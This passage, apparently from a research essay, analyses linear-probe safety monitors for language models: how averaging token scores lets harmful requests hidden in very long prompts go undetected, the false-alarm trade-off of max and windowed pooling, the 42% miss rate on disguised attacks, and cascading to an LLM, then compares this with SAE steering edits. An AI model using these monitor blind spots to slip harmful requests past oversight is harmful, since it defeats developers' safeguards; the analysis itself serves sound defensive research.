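The linear probe found most of the short attacks but almost none of the long ones, because it averages scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 200-token prompt containing the request averages 2 and is flagged, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages about −1 and is missed.

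Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a false alarm occurs in 0.02% of 200-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts. This helps explain why the last probe in the table flagged so many harmless prompts. Taking the highest average within a window of ten tokens was a good compromise, and it avoided training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

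The same arithmetic applies to an edit that acts wherever an SAE feature fires. A feature that almost never fires by mistake on short profiles could still fire somewhere in most long documents, so tests of edits should report results separately by document length. The window-based probe solved the length problem but still missed 42% of disguised attacks.

Kramár and colleagues' system accepted the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. Developers could handle edits similarly by having a human review documents that an SAE reconstructs badly.

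These results are weak evidence of whether edits would work in the same system. Developers can run a monitor on real traffic and count its mistakes without affecting any answer. Its errors also have limited consequences, because the developers decide what happens after an alarm. An edit changes the answers directly, and good detection doesn't guarantee control. The published error rates also come from test sets, some of which contain samples of real traffic, rather than from the probes' performance in deployment.

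In May 2024, Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, but as a demonstration, not a test of whether the edit carries over. The studies of race, gender, refusal and style edits report no results on live traffic. Karvonen and Marks reached the third stage with real résumés. Ahsan and Wallace reached it with clinical notes, where their edit mostly failed. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs as research tools, describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production.
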